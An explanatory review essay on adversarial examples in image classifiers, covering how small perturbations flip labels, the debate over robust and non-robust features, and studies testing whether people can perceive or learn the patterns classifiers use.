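# Can people be trained to see what image classifiers see?

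## How classifiers and people recognise images, and where they differ

An image classifier is a trained computer model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat", "frog" or "truck". Good classifiers and people mostly give the same answers on ordinary photographs, but they reach those answers differently. For example, someone can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the classifier's label changes to "airplane". Researchers have known of this weakness for more than a decade and have mostly tried to fix it by changing the classifier. They could also test whether practice, instruction or better displays can teach people to see the patterns that classifiers use.

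### From pixels to labels

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier is a long formula that turns this list into one score per category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. A further step converts the scores into probabilities, which can be read as the classifier's confidence.

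The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them automatically, starting from random values and using a large collection of images that people have already labelled. The training program computes the scores for a batch of images, measures how far they are from the correct labels as a single number (the loss), and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Two collections often used in the research are CIFAR-10, which has tiny images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet.

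The classifier is never given a description of a cat. The loss falls whenever the weights use a pattern that goes with the label, whether that is a pair of ears or a faint regularity in the fur that no one has ever pointed out. People tend to categorise objects by overall shape, which psychologists call shape bias.

### Perturbations too small to notice

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually small, computed to make a classifier give a wrong label. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε called the perturbation budget, that stops the correct category from scoring highest for the altered image x + δ. A per-pixel budget caps the change to each value, for instance at 8 grey levels out of 255. A total budget caps the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it in one corner.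 Figures for the two kinds of budget therefore cannot be compared directly.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Say that it answers "cat" when the score is above zero and "not cat" when it is below. It has 150,528 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.001 (some positive, some negative), and a certain photograph of a dog scores −1. The attacker now moves each value by 2/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. A single move raises the score by less than eight millionths. But there are 150,528 moves and they all push the same way:

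150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

The score rises from −1 to +0.18 and the classifier now labels the dog a cat, though no value has changed by more than two levels out of 255 and no pixel looks any different. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.003, nearly four hundred times less, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. An adversarial perturbation may look like noise to a person, but the classifier's weights determine the direction of every shift.

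This argument goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They showed that the score grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, so with enough inputs even a tiny budget ε can produce a large change. When they tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget there was a quarter of the full brightness range, which is plainly visible, although people could still read the digits easily. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave nearly linearly close to any given image, so an attacker can compute the slope of the loss at that image and move every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. GoogLeNet, a large network for ImageNet photographs, changed its answer after a shift no bigger than the smallest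 step that an 8-bit image file records. By 2016 this linear explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).

A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a classifier confidently labels it as a familiar object. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) made such images by starting from random noise instead of a photograph and adjusting the pixel values step by step until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. With ordinary networks, the resulting images still looked like noise.

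They then took a large sample of such images and estimated the effective number of independent directions in which the images vary, a measure called the participation ratio. If λ is the amount of variation in each direction, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and the full number of inputs if the variation is spread evenly. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, images confidently assigned to a single class had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single category.

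On this account, a photograph of a dog always has a nearby image that the network labels "cat" because the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction and so passes close to nearly every point. Salvatore and colleagues quantified this idea with a simplified model, in which the class region is an ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random points is about 512.

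The comparison with people is inexact because the figure of 20 comes from photographs in a data set. People would also recognise cats in sketches, in odd colours and under faint grain, so the true human figure must be higher. Even a corrected figure would not mean that people see cats in static.

### Robust and non-robust features

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not what the weights respond to or whether a person could learn anything from it. If a classifier's sensitivities are accidents of its training, a person who studied them would learn only about that classifier, not about cats. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these sensitivities are responses to real regularities in the images.

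Their definitions use two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all the images. E is the average over images and their labels.

- A feature is useful if it goes along with the label: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if it still goes along with the label after the worst change that the budget allows: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.
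- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the other for every γ from zero upwards.

Suppose that half the images are cats, and that the linear classifier's score is exactly +1 for every cat and −1 for everything else. Then y · f(x) is always 1, and no feature could be more useful. Under a budget of 2/255, though, the worst case is 1 − 1.18 = −0.18. The feature then gives the wrong answer, so it is non-robust. With half that budget, 1/255, the worst case is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, and the same feature is robust. Robustness therefore depends on the budget, which researchers choose largely by what people fail to notice. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour a tail over an equally predictive speckle.

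To show that such features exist in real photographs, they ran an experiment that has shaped the debate ever since. It went as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original, correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, in one version at random and in another by a fixed rule (every class took the label of the next class on the list, so that in CIFAR-10 cats became "deer").
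3. They perturbed the image until the network assigned it to the target class. The total budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which would come to about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly, and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad animal classes.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and no others.
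6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet when the target labels were chosen at random, the new network still correctly classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% of those from Restricted ImageNet. Training on the original data gave 95.3% and 96.6%. Only the perturbations linked the images to their false labels, so they must have contained something that also distinguishes real cats from real deer.

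With random targets, the perturbations might have added a trace of the target's visible shape, and later analysis did find a small amount of such leakage. The fixed rule largely rules out this explanation, because everything visible in the image then points to the wrong class. A person who learned from such a set would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong, yet the network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues also generated the CIFAR-10 perturbations with a robust classifier, one trained on perturbed images so that small changes affect its answers less. Accuracy then dropped to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% under the fixed rule, as expected if the useful signal lay in the ordinary network's non-robust features.

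The same idea explains why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs come to depend on similar brittle patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also misled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Later work has confirmed the central result but weakened some of the claims built on it. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that networks trained on the false labels classified ordinary images well. Ilyas and colleagues had also reported that ordinary training gave a fairly robust network when it used a "robust" training set, which kept only what a robust classifier responds to. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated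 this test, the network classified only 2.0% of images correctly when each pixel could be changed by up to 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on perturbed images.

Crawford and colleagues also divided adversarial examples into two sorts. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting weights, and checked whether a perturbation also changed the copies' answers. If it did, it had altered a regularity in the data, a non-robust feature. If it did not, it had exploited a flaw specific to one set of weights, which they called an adversarial bug. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs in a footnote. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks at very small perturbation budgets, but non-robust features came to dominate as the budget grew. After random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts,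 about 86% of the images made to exploit bugs went back to their correct label, whereas 95% of standard adversarial images kept the false one. The distinction matters a good deal for training people, because a bug contains no information about what the pictured objects look like.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are really features. They reasoned that a real feature of cats should help under any sensible way of learning from images, so they took images that carried only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One was the usual training with labels, and the other three used no labels and had the network learn by, for example, filling in missing patches. For each method, they divided the accuracy from the restricted images by the accuracy from the originals, then kept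 the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. The relabelling result still holds for classifiers trained with labels, which are the ones at issue here, but the finding makes these patterns less worth learning, because a person who mastered them might have learned something of narrow use.

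*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives more reason for hope. It reports that a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful still scored well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. This suggests that the two kinds of feature are entangled and depend on the same underlying patterns, so the non-robust ones might be easier to interpret than the noise-like perturbations make them seem. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on data with a particular structure, a two-layer network given standard training learns mainly the non-robust feature. This supports Ilyas and colleagues in principle, but is weaker evidence about networks in use.

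On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that classifiers use and people overlook, and that some adversarial perturbations work by manipulating these patterns while others exploit quirks of a single network. People are unlikely to learn anything general from perturbations of the second kind.

### What "seeing" can mean, and how to test for it

To see what a classifier sees could mean at least four things:

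- noticing that someone has altered an image;
- predicting the label that the classifier will give;
- using the classifier's pattern to categorise ordinary images;
- seeing the object that the classifier reports.

Noticing that an image has been altered, predicting a classifier's label for it, and seeing the object that the label names are different abilities, and success at one does not show that a person has another. An observer may spot faint grain in a patch of clear sky, and so know that someone has tampered with the photograph, but have no idea whether the classifier will answer "airplane" or "frog". Another may use what they know about classifiers to predict the label "tiger" for a patch of orange and black stripes, but see only stripes. A person who has heard that there is a cat in an image of noise may come to see one, much as people see faces in clouds, and be no better at guessing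 the label of the next noise image.

The network in the relabelling experiment used the pattern on ordinary images, which is the hardest of the four to test in people. People can already tell cats from deer by looking at the animals, so a correct answer does not show that they used the speckle. An experimenter has to find categories that the participants do not know, or images without the familiar cues.

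One standard psychological test is the forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the offered answers, such as which of two images was altered or whether a patch of noise is "cat" or "truck". Chance performance is therefore known (50% with two options), and participants provide data even when they feel they are guessing. A score reliably above chance shows that participants picked up some information from the images, but it does not show that they saw a cat, since "cat" may only have been the better of two poor answers.

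Plain accuracy has a weakness when people judge one image at a time, because some of them say "altered" at the slightest doubt and others hardly ever. Sensitivity, or d-prime, separates the skill from the leaning. It uses the hit rate H (the share of altered images that the observer calls altered) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of untouched images that the observer also calls altered):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

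Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d-prime of about 2. A much more suspicious observer with 98% hits and 50% false alarms also has a d-prime of about 2, but if half the images are altered, the first observer is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. Someone who calls 90% of images altered, whatever they look like, has 90% hits and 90% false alarms, and therefore a d-prime of zero.

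Studies of training need to distinguish perceptual learning from greater wariness. Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in telling stimuli apart that comes from practice. A course that only makes people warier raises both hits and false alarms, which can look like learning if the experimenter counts only the hits. Perceptual learning raises d-prime, and the increase persists for some time after practice ends. Whether it transfers to new images or to another classifier's patterns has to be tested separately.

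### The gap in 2026

Salvatore and colleagues judge that, after a decade of work on defences, neural networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision". Even the most robust networks in their study confidently assigned classes to a far wider range of images than natural photographs cover.

The gap between people and machines on unaltered images is now small, and much of what remains is in visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The models were large language models, which do far more than classify images, and most could take images as well as text. One typical question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when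 a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

These easy questions are weighted towards the models' weak points, because each family of four was developed from a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong in trials in May and June 2026. Models did worse on *HumanSightBench* (2026), where the best of eight found the right answer within three tries for 65.6% of the 2,876 visual questions. Neither collection was built to test models on adversarial perturbations. Both include only questions that people can answer, so they can show where people see something that a machine misses, but not where a classifier uses a pattern that people overlook.

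## Three views on whether people can learn to see what classifiers see

There are three views on whether training could give people access to a classifier's patterns. On the practice view, labelled examples and feedback are enough. On the limit view, people cannot learn many of the patterns because of how human vision and learning work. On the translation view, people can learn the patterns, but only after someone has put them into a visible form. Few researchers have addressed the question directly, and most were studying something else, often whether neural networks are good models of human vision. The argument for each view therefore takes its premises from several works, and the researchers who supply a premise do not always accept the conclusion.

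### Practice is enough

The case for practice runs as follows.

1. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the category, and classifiers use these patterns while people overlook them.
2. With practice, people can become sensitive to predictive patterns that they could not see before, even if nobody can describe the patterns to them.
3. Untrained people already respond a little to the patterns that classifiers use, so practice has something to build on.
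4. The classifier's patterns are of a kind that practice can reach.
5. Therefore enough practice with feedback would let people see what classifiers see.

Premise 1 comes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose relabelling experiment showed that a network could learn such patterns from nothing but images and labels.

The best support for premise 2 comes from medicine. According to research reviewed in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), radiologists can tell normal from abnormal scans at better than chance after seeing them for between a fifth and half a second, and untrained people cannot. Even when no lesion is visible, radiologists can detect the abnormality from the healthy breast of a woman who has cancer in the other one, and they rate normal-looking mammograms as more abnormal when the woman went on to develop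 cancer two or three years later. They often cannot say what in the image gave them the impression.

Raat and colleagues compare this with recognising a beach or a forest at a glance. Children presumably learn this from remarks such as "we are at the beach", not from a list of a beach's features. A classifier in training gets similar feedback, only a label. Raat and colleagues found that people with no medical background could learn to detect signs of cancer in mammograms from images and feedback alone, although not everyone did. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020) reports the same result.

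*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) supports premise 3 with the finding that people guess a classifier's labels for many adversarial images more often than chance. The paper also suggests that training might make people better at this, which is the closest thing to a published defence of the practice view.

Nobody appears to have defended premise 4 in general, or the full conclusion. A pattern can be real and predictive even if people can't learn to perceive it. A dog whistle, for example, reliably brings the dog, but no amount of practice will let an adult hear it. Some of the mammogram evidence also fits the conclusion poorly. Raat and colleagues gave the same images to human learners and to a network built to detect breast cancer. The network struggled with the images that had no visible lesion, and those were among the images on which some of the learners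 improved. These people had learned something new from feedback, but apparently not what the network had learned.

### Human vision sets a limit

Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, have supplied most of the case for a limit.

1. People recognise objects mainly by global properties, above all overall shape, whereas networks use whatever predicts the label.
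2. This difference does not come only from what each has seen. When the useful features change, networks switch to the new ones and people mostly keep to the old.
3. Working out which of many local details goes with which category takes more memory and attention than people have.
4. Many of the patterns that classifiers use are local details, or combinations of a great many of them.
5. Therefore practice will not give people these patterns.

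In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in "fundamentally different ways". They think people mostly make educated guesses at a network's label from superficial cues such as colour, so they would accept premise 3 of the practice argument only in a very weak sense.

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) argue for a limit on learning. If people favour shape only because it was the best guide in the world they grew up in, they should drop it in new surroundings where something else predicts better. If the preference comes from how the visual system works, or from limited mental resources, it should persist. In their experiments, people mostly stayed with shape while networks switched, including networks that earlier training had taught to favour shape.

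Some participants could not learn certain cues even after the experimenters told them what to look for. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that the task demanded too much of their memory. Someone trying to find out which of five coloured parts matters has to hold all five colours in mind and compare them with those in earlier examples, whereas a network does not have this memory limit.

Premise 3 is still the most open to doubt, because people do not learn everything by deliberate comparison. The radiologist's first impression is of the whole image and does not depend on examining its parts one by one. Memory limits may therefore prevent people from learning patterns they have to piece together, but not patterns that change the overall look of an image.

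The Bristol group also claims less than the conclusion in step 5. Malhotra and colleagues accept that with much more training some people might switch to certain features other than shape, and that a lifetime of exposure may have helped to create the preference for shape. They make a strong case against expecting much from a modest amount of practice. In a reply to critics, Bowers and several co-authors make a similar point about networks, saying it is far from certain that they will arrive at the solutions of human vision just by training on the right tasks and data. If that is correct, we can't count on more examples to close the gap, whether we are training people or networks.

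A weaker version of the limit concerns the eye. In one example, tiny changes to every pixel of a panda photograph make a network label it "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon there, even when forced to choose. Many such changes are too small to alter how a monitor displays any pixel. The network receives the pixel values directly, but a person sees them on a screen, with limited acuity and contrast sensitivity, so practice cannot help with patterns the eye does not detect.

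Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons why acuity cannot be the main explanation. First, a single method of generating fooling images produced some that people could match to the network's label and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that the network used invisible details only in the second group. Second, some attacks fool networks with changes that people can see, such as altering a picture's colours or turning an object to an unusual angle. In these cases people can see the features that the network relies on, but ignore them.

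So acuity explains why people miss the faintest perturbations, but little else. The limit comes from displays as much as from people. A program can multiply a change of two grey levels by fifty so that anyone can see it, but with an ordinary network the result usually looks like coloured static.

### The patterns need translating first

Making a pattern visible is therefore not the same as making it intelligible, and the translation view starts from this difference.

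1. Perturbations that look like noise contain traces of patterns that people can recognise.
2. A robust classifier responds more to those recognisable patterns, so a program can use it to exaggerate them in an image.
3. People who study the exaggerated images, or who learn an explanation that researchers have checked, afterwards do better on ordinary images.
4. People do not pick up the same patterns from the raw images.
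5. Therefore people can learn what classifiers see, provided that someone translates it first.

Premise 1 builds on evidence from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are entangled. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations naturally contain features people can identify, whether the attacker aims for a particular wrong label or any wrong label, and that these features help fool the network.

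Premise 2 depends on a side effect of training on perturbed images. The pixel changes that would most raise a robust network's score for "dog" tend to look meaningful to people, not like noise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used such changes to make training images clearer, and learners who practised on these images then did better on unmodified ones. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues instead taught eye doctors retinal features that the researchers had found with a classifier's help. Both results bear directly on premise 3. Because of them, the translation view is the only one of the three whose central claim researchers have tested more or less as it stands.

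Premise 4 has weaker support. Before their training, the eye doctors did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's, and Korot, Pontikos and Liu note that clinicians knew of no distinct difference. But eye doctors have no reason to guess a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and nobody corrects them when they are wrong. Their failure shows only that ordinary clinical experience did not reveal the pattern, and practice with feedback might still have revealed it.

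Ilyas and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation may look sensible because the method that produced it filtered out whatever people would find senseless. Enhancement with a robust classifier may have the same fault, since it teaches people what the robust classifier sees, and the ordinary classifier may be using something else.

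How serious this is depends on what non-robust features are made of. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two possibilities, containments and ensembles. A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. An attacker can change the useless part, but all the predictive value lies in the robust part, so a person who learns only the robust part misses nothing. However, Ilyas and colleagues point out that containments cannot explain their relabelling result. A network trained on perturbations of the useless part would have learned nothing useful and failed on ordinary photographs.

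An ensemble combines many features that are each nearly useless alone. Suppose that 10,000 pixels are each slightly brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, so that a guess based on one pixel is right 50.8% of the time. If the pixels vary independently, a guess based on their average is right about 98% of the time. Someone who inspected the picture patch by patch would find almost nothing to learn, and no single patch would make a good textbook illustration. A translation would have to convey the slight difference in overall brightness, which a robust classifier might well ignore because an attacker could reverse it by changing each pixel very slightly.

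### Whether the patterns are worth learning

The three views are about what people can learn. Whether they should learn it depends partly on whether the classifier's patterns are in any sense worse than the ones people already use.

Aleksander Mądry, a co-author of Ilyas, thinks that nothing in the data makes the patterns classifiers use worse than the ones people use. In his slides for the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, he replaces the labels "dog" and "cat" with "tap" and "toc". The real labels are as meaningless to a network as these are to us, so it can sort the pictures by speckle as validly as by ears. He therefore calls adversarial examples "largely a human phenomenon."

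Suppose a classifier has the average brightness of the 10,000 pixels and also a measure of shape, and that shape alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. If both measures follow bell curves, the best rule combines them and is right nearly 99% of the time, so a classifier that ignored brightness would be less accurate. Now an attacker shifts every pixel by 4% of its normal variation, in whichever direction favours the wrong animal. Shape doesn't change, but the accuracy of the combined rule falls to 9%.

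The shift looks trivial to a person. But the average of 10,000 pixels varies so little between pictures of cats that the attacker has moved it by four standard deviations, whereas cats and dogs differ in shape by only two. Relative to the variation in the data, the attacker has made a bigger change than swapping a cat's shape for a dog's. Ilyas and colleagues proved for a simplified model of this kind that the weakness comes from a mismatch between the distance people use to limit the attacker's changes and the distance implied by the spread of the data.

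Mądry's remark leaves open whether the pattern belongs to cats. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, but it has also been "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it. Goodman asked why the evidence supports "emeralds are green" and not "emeralds are grue". W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out properties like green because tracking them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner observes that this justifies trusting the human sense of similarity only as a useful habit. It does not show that properties outside that sense would be useless for prediction, so a pattern is not suspect merely because people cannot see it.

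Successful prediction also doesn't prove that a pattern is a real feature of the object. Buckner thinks the debate has been stuck on a choice between signal and noise, and he borrows a third category, the artefact, from signal processing. An artefact carries useful information but arises partly from the method of observation. Lens flare in a photograph shows where the light sources are, but its form depends as much on the lens as on the lights. When an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine, which happened nowhere else during his stay. The jagged shimmer in his vision was therefore a perfect predictor of being in that forest, though it was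 not a feature of the forest.

Some of a network's patterns may be like that shimmer, but Buckner warns against dismissing all of them. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. These contrasts are real and may explain why a mating display works. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares to suggest a bright future, so in that film they were part of the intended picture.

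Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. First, researchers could classify the odd features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. Second, they could analyse the same data with very different methods and put more trust in features that several methods find. Non-robust features have mixed results on this test. Different network designs trained with labels pick up similar ones, but Li and colleagues found that these features helped much less when networks learned without labels. Third, researchers could intervene, testing whether they can use a feature to change the thing they are studying. A drug that stops the migraine changes nothing in the forest, but if biologists could use a pattern to make a protein fold differently, that would be good evidence that the pattern was real. He accepts that this last test may be too strict for some sciences.

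Buckner also asks the question that matters most for training: "If humans could recognize them, would we use them in our own categorizations?" Sometimes people clearly should not. Mądry cites a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and networks that detected where an X-ray had been taken and adjusted their predictions accordingly. Since anyone can see a ruler, a student who practised on those skin photographs with feedback might learn the cue in minutes, but using it would make them a worse doctor.

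People may also gain little from learning a classifier's patterns for everyday objects. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, notes that people recognise things accurately while apparently making no use of non-robust features. It adds that the distinction between robust and non-robust features has remained vague. The case for learning a classifier's patterns is stronger in fields where human judgement is poor, such as difficult medical images, but there it matters a great deal whether the pattern comes from the tissue or from the camera. Someone whose job is to anticipate a classifier's mistakes, however, has good reason to learn about the ruler, because the classifier will go on using it.

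### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on four points that experiments can test.

- Existing sensitivity. If practice is enough, untrained people should already respond to adversarial patterns, at least weakly, and across many kinds of image. The Bristol group expects any agreement with the machine to shrink once the wrong answers on offer share the same colours and outlines as the right one. The translation view needs no sensitivity to the raw patterns at all.

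- Learnability with feedback. The practice view predicts steady improvement on new images from labels alone. The limit view predicts that people will improve where a global property such as shape or overall colour gives the answer, and will stay near chance on local details even when they know what to look for. Here the sharpest conflict is between the mammogram studies and *Feature blindness*, and the type of pattern may turn out to explain it.

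- The value of translation. If translation is necessary, people who train on enhanced images or checked explanations should beat people who spend the same time on ordinary images, and the advantage should remain when everyone is tested on ordinary images. An equal result would favour plain practice. If neither group improved, the limit view would gain.

- Durability when the source of the images changes. A skill may fail on images from another hospital, another classifier or a newer image generator. Practice on raw patterns should carry over only as far as the new source shares them. Translated features ought to travel better if they belong to the objects themselves, but they can also carry the biases of a data set. Talbot and colleagues warn that enhanced pictures of melanoma might teach people how it looks on pale skin only. Skills can also fade with time. The learners in the study by Raat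 and colleagues kept little of their improvement after a week, and among radiologists the ability to sense an abnormality at a glance goes with the number of cases they read each year, not with their years of experience.

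## Whether untrained people already respond to adversarial patterns

The practice view assumes that untrained people already respond a little to the patterns that classifiers use. Three research groups tested this between 2018 and 2023. They found anything from broad agreement between people and machines to almost none, largely because they used different images and asked different questions.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

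Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make perturbations that would mislead people as well as networks. An attacker can read a network's weights but not a brain's. However, perturbations made for one network often mislead others, so the researchers treated the human observer as another network whose weights were unknown and designed the experiment to make this transfer as likely as possible.

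They computed each perturbation against an ensemble of ten networks. A change that fools all ten is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network, so it is more likely to fool another. Each network received the image through a simulated retina that blurred it increasingly towards the edges, as the eye does. Without this blur, the perturbation could have relied on fine detail near the edges, which a person looking at the centre would not see.

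They also showed each image very briefly, for two reasons. People rarely mistake a cat for a dog when they can look for as long as they like, so a small influence would not show up in their answers. A brief view also leaves the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. The networks have no such feedback, so the brain may work more like them under these conditions.

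Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial they saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. The choices were cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage, so guessing would be right half the time. The adversarial pattern changed each pixel by at most 32 grey levels out of 255. The change is visible on a screen, but someone with time to look still sees the original animal. The researchers left out pictures with large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs and people could have answered from the colour alone.

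Any visible grain might make a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues compared each perturbed picture with a control that had the same perturbation added upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and nearly the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two outside networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time.

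People made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs did worse with it than with the flipped one, as did 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. The whole team later joined a larger group, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), to reanalyse the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimated that errors rose by an average of between 4 and 9 percentage points, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66, meaning the two averages were about two thirds of a standard deviation apart.

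In another condition, both answers were wrong and the perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. Loss of detail would make the aeroplane harder to recognise but would give no reason to prefer "dog". People chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups of categories, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. They also answered faster where the bias was stronger, as one would expect if the perturbation made them more confident.

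This condition is the better evidence because the flipped control doesn't fully account for obscured detail. A perturbation fitted to the picture can cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one will often miss them. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time with the cats and dogs, and these participants still made errors on 13.5% of the pictures with the fitted perturbation, compared with 8.9% for the flipped one. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may come from obscured detail.

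Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that the perturbations broke up some edges, sharpened others, altered textures and used dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. In one cat picture that already looked somewhat like a dog, the resemblance weakened when the researchers used fewer networks or removed the simulated retina. The retina mattered less than they had thought, since Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong benefit from it.

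### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone instead used images that other researchers had made to fool machines, without considering human vision. They told participants that a machine had looked at some pictures and given surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. They recruited 200 people online for each of seven experiments and 400 for an eighth.

The main set was 48 fooling images, made up of stripes, curves and patches of colour, which the network AlexNet labelled as familiar things such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". When participants chose between the network's label and one drawn at random from the other 47, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone recognised that random alternatives might make the choice easy, since a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. They ran the test again with the network's second-ranked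 label as the alternative, for example "pretzel" against "bagel". Agreement fell to 62%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

In two further experiments, participants saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the network's answer and the other said what the picture was, and both agreed with the network about equally often. The remaining experiments used fooling images that resemble television static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants scored above chance.

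Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify images, including adversarial ones. They suggest that fooling images look like bagels in the loose sense that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and they did not claim that people saw the objects. A network has to give every image a label, so its output cannot show whether an image only resembles an object or could be taken for one.

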